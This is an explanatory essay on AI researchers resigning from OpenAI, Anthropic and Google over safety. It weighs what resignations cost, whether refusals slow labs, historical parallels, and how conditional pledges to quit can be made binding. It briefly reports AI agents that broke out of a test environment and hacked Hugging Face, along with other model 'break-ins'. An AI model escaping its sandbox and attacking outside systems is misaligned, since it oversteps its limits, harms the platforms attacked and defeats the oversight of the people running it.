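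He expected to lose most of his family's wealth but lost none of it. His sincerity should be judged by the loss he expected, because he made his decision on that basis. Even if he had thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, his expected loss would have been about $850,000. Few people would risk that much for a belief they didn't hold. Outsiders also had unusually good proof of the risk, since the company's own documents described it.

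The change in OpenAI's exit terms is the best-documented result of any resignation over AI risk. Altman responded directly to Piper's report, and the company wrote to the people affected. Piper and her sources deserve credit for the change along with Kokotajlo. It did not affect how OpenAI builds models. Former staff now have less to lose by criticizing the company, so more of them can speak, but doing so is weaker evidence of their sincerity than it was of Kokotajlo's.

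### Jan Leike moves to a rival

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the week of Piper's first report. He had co-led its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. He disagreed with management about the company's basic priorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". He posted this complaint the day before Altman disowned the threat to people's shares, so he may have thought he was risking his own, whose value isn't public.

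Less than two weeks later Leike joined Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $18 billion. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, by September 2026 its planned listing could have valued it at close to $2 trillion. If Anthropic paid Leike partly in shares, as labs usually do, leaving OpenAI may have made him much richer than staying would have, though he couldn't have known that at the time. His move was evidence that he trusted Anthropic more than OpenAI, but hardly evidence that he thought frontier labs should stop.

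OpenAI broke up the superalignment team the same week and moved its remaining members to other groups. This was a poor result for someone who wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety.

### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years, and called the race to build human-level AI a very risky gamble. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI more quietly later that year. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that before leaving, Cunningham sent an internal message accusing the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm.

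The letter in Landymore's title is by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 after leading its research on safeguards. Sharma wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises and that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave up a senior post and hoped to study poetry, which suggests he meant what he wrote, but the letter is so vague that it's hard to tell what he wanted Anthropic to change.

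Several researchers left Google DeepMind over the following months. One of them, who had worked on alignment, resigned in July over Google's contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that he had already persuaded more than 250 colleagues to back a petition and sent managers a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The researcher has since warned about AI escaping human control, but he did not give that as his reason for leaving.

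Josh Engels left the same company's safety team to join METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. He said he had enjoyed his work and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because the stakes were so high, as The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports. Those offers make his sacrifice clearer than most, since he could have moved to another frontier lab. His colleague Bilal Chughtai also resigned, and planned to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risks. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) covers both men.

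Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who worked on tools for designing AI chips, left at the end of September. He considers the pursuit of superintelligence "inherently irresponsible", and he said practically every other project he could find at Google would speed AI up. He concedes in Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* that his departure would have only a very small, though nonzero, effect on the pace of AI.

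David Robinson is probably the most senior of the recent critics. He was a leader in OpenAI's safety systems team and resigned around the start of October after three and a half years. He told NPR that OpenAI had grown by releasing products and learning from the results, an approach that had worked for chatbots but was too careless for AI agents, which act on their own. He wanted backup systems like those at airports and nuclear power stations, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026)).

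Zarkesh, whose letter appeared on 26 November, is the latest. He left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He thinks its distrust of OpenAI and China has sped up the race and made cooperation harder. He says his doubts grew much stronger during hundreds of conversations after he left, and that he hadn't noticed how much he had been rationalising his work. His letter therefore goes further than the doubts that made him resign, so his sacrifice is weaker evidence for its stronger claims.

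Journalists have described these resignations as a wave, but Coxon's, on 8 September, did not cause all of the others. Engels announced his departure on 12 September but had left about three weeks earlier, and Zarkesh left at about the end of August. O'Callahan had long planned to leave before a backpacking trip and said the timing was a coincidence. Coxon may still have encouraged some of these people to speak.

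Counts of resignations can also mislead, because people change jobs for many reasons. Infobae counts at least 14 senior departures from OpenAI in 2026, but they include managers of operations and products. In August, Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left with at least three prominent colleagues to found a start-up that will automate AI research, which many of the others who resigned fear.

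Some people lose their jobs without resigning. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of passing on sensitive information without following the proper procedures. The three told OpenAI's board that they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal was terrifying for those who remained. A research manager replied that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. The dismissals are evidence of the researchers' sincerity only if they knew they were risking their jobs, and OpenAI disputes their account of what they did. But the case gives remaining staff a reason to think that they may lose their jobs by raising concerns internally, just as they would by resigning.

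### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old Cambridge-trained mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a major AI platform. Coxon raised his worries with his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". He also talked to Kokotajlo, who told him leaving was the right decision, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*.

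He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. By Wednesday evening the resignation post had over 115 million views, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* later put the figure above 125 million.

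Coxon's shares attracted almost as much interest as his warning. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his first shares would have vested after six. He therefore gave up shares that he would have owned if he had stayed two more months, although the headline's phrase "gave up his equity" could suggest that he handed back shares he already owned. Kokotajlo risked property he had already earned, which is a greater sacrifice for the same amount of money. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, which may well be valuable because he started working there in 2023.

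The timing of his departure is still good evidence that he was sincere. Six months from May is November, when Anthropic listed its shares, and in September people expected the listing even sooner. Someone who wanted money and attention could have waited two months, collected the first shares and then resigned just as publicly. Leaving early makes sense for someone who couldn't bear to continue or who thought the warning was urgent. It would also make sense for someone with a job offer they couldn't delay, but no such offer has become public. How much he gave up is less certain. Mills gave no value for the shares, and Coxon is the only source for the vesting date, although Anthropic could easily correct it if it were wrong.

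Coxon could probably find other work in AI, but he would struggle to return to either company after accusing both of recklessness. In that respect, his resignation is harder to reverse than Khoriaty's choice of a fellowship.

He had trained frontier models at two companies, but he wasn't a safety specialist and had spent only four months at Anthropic. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually "have to cut corners", but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. That admission weakens his claim that neither company was acting responsibly, at least if readers took the claim to mean that he had witnessed misconduct. It also makes him more believable, because someone inventing a scandal would be unlikely to deny having seen one.

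Coxon's claims about what his colleagues think are his best supported. He told WIRED that people at Anthropic themselves used the phrase "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Two senior employees then backed him publicly. Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Coxon's forecasts are less well supported, because nobody at the labs has seen a superintelligence. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, but in October he said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path.

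### Other reasons to leave

People who distrust a resignation usually suspect a motive other than fear. A better offer can explain Leike's move in part and Dean's entirely. It doesn't explain Engels's, unless he preferred METR's work for its own sake, which is possible. He said some friends and family found the choice strange, which suggests that they, at least, saw no career advantage in it.

A dispute with managers is harder to rule out, because disagreeing with a company about safety means disagreeing with its managers. Leike and Robinson both left after concluding that OpenAI's priorities were wrong. An observer can look instead for signs of a grudge, such as criticism of everything the company does. Zarkesh shows few. He calls Anthropic's staff altruistic, believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and gives the company "a great deal of credit" for recent sacrifices. Coxon was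 also fairly generous to the company he had just left.

Landymore suspects many departing researchers of wanting publicity, and writes that such resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or for a start-up they are about to launch or join. Coxon has said that he first decided only to leave, and decided to speak afterwards. This fits with his having considered a quieter move to safety work, though only he can confirm the order of his decisions. Only the publicity he could have expected bears on his motives, and he could have expected some headlines but not 115 million views, since no earlier resignation over AI risk had drawn anything like that response. Fame on this scale may tempt the next person, however, so a similar post by someone else would now be slightly weaker evidence of sincerity than his was.

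Some of the people who resigned were probably already wealthy. Robinson's three and a half years at OpenAI and Zarkesh's nearly two at Anthropic were probably long enough for a good part of their shares to vest, and Mills presumes the same of researchers who had left Google over safety after years of work. A person with several million dollars can give up a salary without much hardship. Wealth makes a resignation less impressive, but it doesn't explain why anyone would resign, since most rich employees stay. Critics who still own shares can also lose money by speaking out. Coxon attacked OpenAI while owning part of it, and his shares would have fallen in value if investors had believed him.

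### What Anthropic's listing changes

Before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, employees could only estimate what their shares were worth. Now that the price is public, if a researcher resigns and says how many shares she gave up, anyone can calculate their value. Outsiders couldn't do this in Coxon's case.

The listing makes leaving cheaper for some employees and more expensive for others. Companies usually stop staff from selling for some months after a listing, but after that a long-serving employee can sell her vested shares. If she then resigns, she loses only her unvested shares, and additional money matters less to most people once they are rich. A recent recruit may have no vested shares and a large grant that has risen in value since she was hired, so she has more to lose than before. The recruit's resignation would be stronger evidence of sincerity, but the long-serving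 employee would probably know more about the danger.

Resignations will also be harder to interpret for a while, because employees who have wanted to leave for years now have a strong incentive to wait until they can sell their shares. If many of them resign in the spring of 2027 and mention safety, some will be sincere but have waited for the money, and others would have left anyway. A resignation just before an employee can sell will deserve more attention than one just after.

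A public share price also gives departing critics new reasons to soften their criticism if they still own Anthropic shares, or to exaggerate it if they have bet on the price falling. Journalists will need to ask them about both. A general warning may not move the price much, because investors have already read one in Anthropic's prospectus. By NDTV's count, 94 of its 335 pages are devoted to warnings, including that AI could threaten humanity's existence. A former employee would have to reveal something more specific to tell investors anything new.

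### What followed

Robinson complained that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while continuing to train and release them. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company kept strengthening its safety practices and paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. The reply included no commitment to a new policy.

Both companies have slowed some of their work since the summer, but the evidence is too weak to credit this to resignations. They had already paused some training to investigate their models' break-ins before Coxon left, and Nolan attributes those pauses partly to an employees' letter in July. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman soon agreed. By November, according to Zarkesh, Anthropic had brought in external evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved many researchers to safety work. Coxon,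 the Hugging Face attack, the July letter and the prospect of regulation may each have hastened these decisions, and nobody outside the companies can separate their effects.

Politicians also reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which it says a decade of hearings had failed to do. The timing makes some influence plausible, but Sanders already wanted AI regulation, and a summer of hacking by AI agents had given every senator a reason to act. Solender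 traces the alarm to warnings from Anthropic "insiders", plural, so Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs, may deserve part of the credit.

The link to Coxon's resignation is stronger in New York. Julie Menin, the speaker of the city council, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, and she probably would not have chosen a little-known pretraining researcher if he had not resigned so publicly. Kokotajlo and the DeepMind researcher who had left over the Pentagon contract testified remotely. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon told the council a proposed "kill switch" for rogue AI systems might help in the short term, but that the world needed a slowdown in frontier development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sent representatives, but only after Menin's office had warned that it could subpoena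 them, so their attendance had more to do with her subpoena power than with his resignation.

At the hearing, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know how likely a catastrophe was, and that a chance of 1, 10 or 20 per cent would be equally unacceptable. Asked about the dismissed researchers, she said she had played no part in the decision and that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation (Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

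One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for violations they report. This would make it easier for an employee with a mortgage to come forward, but it would also attract people who mainly want the money, so coming forward would no longer be much evidence of sincerity. That may not matter, because investigators would have to establish that the company broke the rules before any reward was paid, and they could do that without trusting the whistleblower's motives. The bill would not help a researcher who resigns over what superintelligence might do in five years, because she has no violation to report.

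## Does refusing to work on frontier models matter if others take the job?

A lab can usually replace someone who refuses to work for it, so her refusal reduces the lab's output by less than she would have contributed. The size of the reduction depends on how scarce her skills are, how many others refuse with her, and which work she refuses, since some people who object to frontier scaling can stay in the industry.

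### Four ways to refuse

The simplest refusal is to turn down a job at a lab. It costs the difference between the lab's pay and the next best offer. A commenter on the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Someone who takes a $150,000 nonprofit job instead may give up $400,000 a year, and hardly anyone will know, because labs don't publish lists of people who rejected them. The public knows that Josh Engels turned down Anthropic and OpenAI only because he said so.

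An employee can also stay and decline a particular project. She keeps her salary and shares but risks a poor review, a missed promotion or dismissal. Her manager and teammates know she refused, but outsiders find out only if somebody tells them. Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. In June, Bloomberg reported that a senior executive had postponed the feature, although another of its sources said the engineers had only narrowed its scope.

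Moving from capability work to safety work in the same lab usually requires the least sacrifice, since the person keeps her pay, shares and colleagues. Outsiders may notice her new job title, but they can't tell whether she is frightened or just finds the new problems more interesting. She may also still contribute to scaling. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as a safety technique, but it arguably also sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much safety research reduces risk on balance. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is harsher, arguing that most safety work at the labs "enables or excuses continued scaling".

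A researcher can also publicly renounce a whole line of research. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a widely used system for recognising objects in images. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. He gave up the field he was known for, and anyone could look for new papers to check that he kept his word. Other developers released a fourth version of YOLO two months after his announcement.

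### What a lab loses

YOLO's fourth version illustrates the replaceability argument. If a lab has more applicants than posts, it can replace anyone who refuses and the work still gets done, so the refusal is a sacrifice that changes nothing. This conclusion follows only if the replacement arrives at once and is just as good, and usually neither is true.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher leaves a lab, her post stays empty for four months, and her replacement is 80 per cent as productive. In the first year, the lab loses all of her work for a third of the year and a fifth of it for the other two thirds:

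(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.47 researcher-years

A researcher-year here is the work she would have done in a year. The lab loses about 0.47 researcher-years in the first year and 0.2 in each later year. Over three years that comes to about 0.87 of her three researcher-years, or 29 per cent. If she had turned down an offer instead of leaving, the lab might have had a runner-up ready to hire. If it filled the job after one month, it would lose about 0.27 researcher-years in the first year.

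These figures describe one lab, and the effect on the industry depends on where the replacement comes from. Suppose the lab hires him from a rival, and the rival replaces him with a newcomer who is 60 per cent as productive as the woman who left. Each lab then loses 0.2 researcher-years a year, so the industry loses 0.4. If she joins the rival herself, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, the industry loses little and may even gain a researcher.

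80,000 Hours also finds the replaceability argument weak. It argues that a job offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. The labs' high salaries and fast hiring also suggest that they are short of talent. 80,000 Hours adds that there is a strong moral case against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it. A hired killer, for example, is still guilty if the client could have hired someone else.

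People also use replaceability as a reason to join. A careful engineer may think that somebody will fill the post, so it had better be her. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* identifies three assumptions in this argument: she won't advance the models' capabilities more than another engineer would, she will make them safer, and she could do nothing more useful outside the lab, for example in policy. The first two are hard to satisfy together, because someone talented enough to improve safety more than the next candidate would is probably also better at whatever else the lab asks of her.

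### When a refusal takes away more

Refusals matter more when skills are scarce. If one qualified person withdraws, labs compete for the rest and pay rises. Higher pay attracts some people from other work and leads employers to cut some posts, and it keeps rising until these two effects together make up for the missing person. If a given rise in pay leads employers to cut d posts and attracts s extra people, then:

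fall in the number employed for each refusal = d ÷ (d + s)

When d and s are equal, each refusal reduces employment by half a person. The reduction rises to 0.8 if the skill takes years to learn and s is only a quarter of d, and falls to 0.2 if newcomers are plentiful and s is four times d. Few people have trained a frontier model, so s is probably small for the most experienced researchers. But labs spend so much on computing power that higher salaries may hardly affect their hiring, which would make d small as well. It is therefore unclear from the formula how much a refusal reduces employment at frontier labs, unless nobody else can do the work at any salary, in which case each refusal reduces it by one person.

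The effect of each refusal also depends on how many other people refuse. Imagine a lab with 20 research posts and only 30 people in the world who can fill them. The ten it doesn't hire are 80 per cent as productive as the 20 it does. If ten of its researchers refuse to work, the ten reserves replace them and the lab loses the equivalent of two researchers, or 0.2 for each refusal. If five more refuse, nobody can replace them and the lab loses another five. The first refusal would have almost no effect, while the eleventh would leave a post empty. Someone who expects to be among the first to refuse therefore has a reason to wait until others commit themselves. Collective pledges to quit are meant to solve this problem.

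A public refusal can also persuade colleagues. If each person who refuses persuades half a colleague, on average, to do the same, one refusal leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 refusals in total, and the lab's first-year loss doubles to about 0.93 researcher-years. That rate is probably optimistic, since several people who left labs around the same time as Jacob Coxon had decided to go before he did.

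Automation makes all of these estimates less certain. As models such as Claude do more of a lab's work, the lab should lose less when a researcher leaves, unless she does one of the few remaining tasks that limit how fast everything else gets done.

### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat went to Los Alamos early in 1944 to work on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb. He had started bomb research in Britain because he feared Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

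Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. It employed thousands of other scientists and engineers, and because he had to keep his reasons secret, he couldn't persuade any of them to follow. The United States tested a bomb the following July and dropped two on Japan in August. People often describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

Many of the scientists had come to Los Alamos because they feared losing a race to Germany, but nearly all of them stayed after the race was over. In a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Rotblat recalled that his colleagues most often said they stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Some researchers say they build frontier models only because a rival would otherwise get there first. Rotblat's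 account rests on his memory of conversations four decades earlier, but it is a reason to doubt that all of these researchers would stop if the rival did.

Rotblat had much more influence after the war. He signed the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war, and two years later he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving the bomb project probably made him more persuasive, but he also spent decades organising, and no one can know how much he would have achieved if he had stayed at Los Alamos until the end.

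### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff had a more immediate effect in 2018. The company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 people had signed by the time The New York Times reported on the letter in April, and the total later reached about 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned.

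On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. A week later it published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

Losing a dozen people's work can't explain Google's decision. At 0.47 researcher-years each, their departure would have taken less than six researcher-years from a company with about 85,000 employees. But nearly 5 per cent of the workforce had signed the letter, and the resignations showed that some of them might really leave. Google also had bad publicity to worry about. The concession was fairly cheap, since early reports valued the contract at at least $9 million, although executives had hoped it would lead to much larger ones.

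The refusal didn't stop the military from getting the technology. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data analysis company Palantir, so Google could be replaced just as its engineers could. In February 2025, after less than seven years, Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. By 2026 it had a new Pentagon contract, and a DeepMind researcher resigned over it. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, had already left over similar work in March 2026. According to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026), she thought OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon needed more deliberation about surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human authorisation.

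Staff who object to frontier scaling have a harder task than the Maven protesters did. Google could give up a small contract and carry on with its main business, but frontier scaling is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more inclined to complain. Managers listen more carefully to a critic who might leave, so how well voice works depends partly on the threat of exit. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

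Hirschman also noticed that people who leave an organisation can still be affected by what it does. A parent who moves her child to a private school still lives among people educated in public schools. Similarly, a researcher who resigns from a lab will still be affected by whatever it builds, and could die because of it. She can only choose whether to complain from inside the lab or outside it.

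Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The next day his colleague Evan Hubinger, who chose to stay, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to align a superintelligence.

The case for leaving is strongest for someone with Coxon's job. He worked on pretraining, and 80,000 Hours thinks that scaling up models probably does more than any other work to hasten dangerous AI. By resigning he stopped contributing to the work he feared, and he no longer had unvested Anthropic shares to protect. Leaving also gave him an audience for his appeal to those who stayed. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him asking lab researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down because "it's happening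 anyway". He didn't ask them to resign, so in Hirschman's terms he used his own exit to encourage voice among those who stayed.

Hubinger's job gives him better reasons to stay. His team looks for flaws in Anthropic's safety methods, so if he left, the lab would lose safety research while it continued scaling. His successor might also be less worried than he is. By staying, he can study unreleased models and argue with the people who decide how to train them. His public reply was also awkward for Anthropic, because he said the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence while it was preparing to sell shares to investors.

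Outsiders may not give Hubinger full credit for that. Another commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* observed that people often assume labs talk about extinction because it is good for business. Someone who believes this will see Hubinger's warning as advertising, even though a company is unlikely to advertise that it has no plan.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes a trap in which everyone sees the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone. On her reading, Coxon decided that the trap was not a good enough reason to keep working, and Hubinger decided that it was. That is plausible, but Hubinger's reply gave no reason for staying. The two men may not disagree about what a worried person should do. 80,000 Hours suggests a rule of thumb against doing work "where a primary effect is to accelerate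 progress" towards transformative AI. Under that rule, a pretraining researcher should leave, but many safety researchers could stay.

They also made each other more believable. Coxon might have looked like an unhappy recent recruit if senior colleagues hadn't confirmed what he said about staff beliefs. Nolan notes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time current employees publicly backed some of the claims. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that researchers still have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Fewer people would probably have noticed either reply if Coxon hadn't resigned.

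### Does staying make a lab look respectable?

Staying may also help a lab in ways that a safety researcher doesn't intend. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that labs can engage in "align-washing", using their alignment research to appear safety-conscious and so avoid stricter rules and attract talented, idealistic recruits. If so, a safety team could make the lab's models somewhat safer and still increase the danger overall by helping the lab grow.

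Hubinger's candour partly answers this objection, because anyone who read his reply knew that Anthropic's safety team didn't think it had solved the problem. But candour can also improve a company's reputation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, he then published a plan to keep building. The plan also proposed pacing the whole industry, so it wasn't only a plan to carry on as before. Still, if a chief executive can agree with a critic and continue the work, a researcher who does the same is unlikely to embarrass him much.

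Hirschman saw a similar problem in the American government during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war stayed in their posts, and their colleagues came to treat them as licensed dissenters, whose objections were predictable and so easy to discount. The doubters could feel they had done their duty while the war continued. Someone in Hubinger's position can reduce this danger by saying what would make him leave. If he would stay whatever Anthropic did, its managers could ignore his objections without fear of losing him.

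Quitting can backfire too. In 2021, a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. El Observador quotes one of them, Benjamin Mann, as saying that safety hadn't been the priority at OpenAI. They gave OpenAI a safety-minded competitor, but they also added another frontier lab to the race that Coxon later condemned.

### What career advisers recommend

People who agree about the danger give very different advice to someone with a job offer from a lab. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* always recommends turning it down. It raises three objections to the argument that worried people should be inside to raise the alarm. Labs are likely to keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, and a new recruit won't soon be senior. A whistleblower can usually act only once, because the lab will move her away from sensitive work afterwards. And there may be no single moment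 when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so she may wait too long.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was taking a job helping to design Claude's character. He put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try. But he argued that some competitors would race ahead whatever Anthropic did, and that even a long pause would be useful partly because it would give researchers time to make AI safe. He thought the good that Anthropic was well placed to do probably outweighed its contribution to the race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be.

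He conceded that people who join a harmful institution should by default expect to strengthen it, but thought that particular jobs could be exceptions and gave Hubinger as an example. He also worried that taking the job would signal more approval of Anthropic than he felt, and he wrote the post partly to say how much he did approve. One reader replied that the post read like a full justification for not working there.

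Carlsmith hadn't signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* either. When a reader asked why, he said he supported the right kind of global ban but had "snagged" on the condition about public support and wanted to think it through. So a person can fear superintelligence and favour banning it, yet still join a lab and not sign a petition against it. An observer who looked only at Carlsmith's actions would badly underestimate how worried he was.

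80,000 Hours falls between these positions. It thinks that some safety, security and policy jobs at the labs are among the most useful anywhere, but that most jobs there mainly speed up AI. It advises people to join only if they are willing to leave, and warns that high pay and shares that vest over several years can keep them there after they think they should go. 80,000 Hours last substantially updated this advice in August 2024, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its current value, so the warning about money has probably become more important.

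Few people are publicly known to have refused to work on scaling frontier models. The clearest examples are Robert O'Callahan, Coxon and Engels, who all became known by leaving their jobs. Public examples of people who turned down a lab's offer from outside, or who asked to come off a training run and stayed at the lab, are harder to find. Such refusals may still be common, since most people who turn down a job tell only the recruiter. But people who refuse privately don't warn anyone or persuade colleagues by doing so. An engineer who wants to do either could publish her offer letter with her reasons for declining, if confidentiality terms allow it and she is willing to give up the chance of another offer.

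## Can a pledge to act later be made to bind?

A researcher who stays at a frontier lab can announce in advance what would make her leave. This is a conditional pledge, a promise to take a stated action if a named event (the trigger) occurs. She keeps her job in the meantime, and her managers learn which decision would make her quit. But she gives up nothing when she makes the promise, so people who don't intend to keep it can make it too. Its credibility depends mainly on what she would lose by backing out.

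### The parts of a pledge

A complete pledge names a trigger, a promised act, someone to judge whether the trigger has occurred, and a penalty for backing out. People often leave out the last two. An invented researcher might write a weak version of "I will resign if my lab does X" like this:

*I will seriously consider leaving if my lab becomes reckless about superintelligence.*

A strong version is longer:

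*I will resign within 30 days if, before the end of 2028, my lab releases a frontier model without first publishing an outside evaluator's report on its dangers. Three people named below will decide by majority whether this has happened. If it has and I have not resigned, they will say so publicly, and the $200,000 I have left with a lawyer will go to charity.*

| Part | Weak pledge | Strong pledge |
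|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The lab "becomes reckless" | The lab releases a frontier model without an outside report, before the end of 2028 |
| Promised act | Consider leaving | Resign within 30 days |
| Judge | The researcher herself | Three named outsiders |
| Penalty | Perhaps some private embarrassment | A public announcement and the loss of $200,000 |

The researcher can hardly break the weak pledge, because she decides what counts as reckless and can consider leaving for as long as she likes. She may also make excuses without noticing, as Shaya Zarkesh said he did during his years at Anthropic. The strong version uses outside judges to catch excuses she misses.

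The strong trigger also has a drawback: outsiders can see whether a lab has published a report, but the lab could do something much more dangerous without releasing anything, such as letting a model design its successor. A trigger closer to that danger would be harder for the judges to check, and confidentiality rules might stop her from telling them what she knew. She could get round this by making a lack of confirmation the trigger, for example by promising to resign unless outside evaluators confirm by a certain date that people still approve every change to the way the lab trains its models.

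### What the penalty does

The two researchers from the earlier example would each lose $500,000 in shares by resigning. Acting on the danger is worth $700,000 to the sincere one and $100,000 to the insincere one. If breaking the pledge carries no penalty, both can make it and enjoy the attention. Nobody can tell them apart until the trigger occurs, when the sincere researcher resigns and the insincere one finds a reason to stay.

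A penalty of $200,000 wouldn't make him resign, because resigning would leave him $400,000 worse off. It might stop him from making the pledge, though, because he now has to reckon with its average cost:

expected cost of an insincere pledge = chance that the trigger occurs × penalty

If the trigger has an even chance of occurring, the pledge costs an insincere researcher $100,000 on average, and he will make it only if the attention it brings is worth more than that to him. A sincere researcher expects to lose nothing by pledging, since she would resign anyway. A penalty can therefore make a pledge informative even if it is too small to make anyone resign. But if the trigger has only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the insincere pledge costs $10,000 on average, so a promise to act on an unlikely event is weak evidence of sincerity.

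The penalty also helps sincere people who may lose their resolve. Suppose that when the time comes, acting on the danger feels worth only $350,000 to her. She would stay if there were no penalty, but with one, resigning leaves her $150,000 worse off and staying leaves her $200,000 worse off, so she resigns. If her shares have risen to $1.5 million, however, she will stay and forfeit the deposit, even if acting is still worth $700,000 to her. A penalty set as a fraction of her shares would bind her more reliably than a fixed sum.

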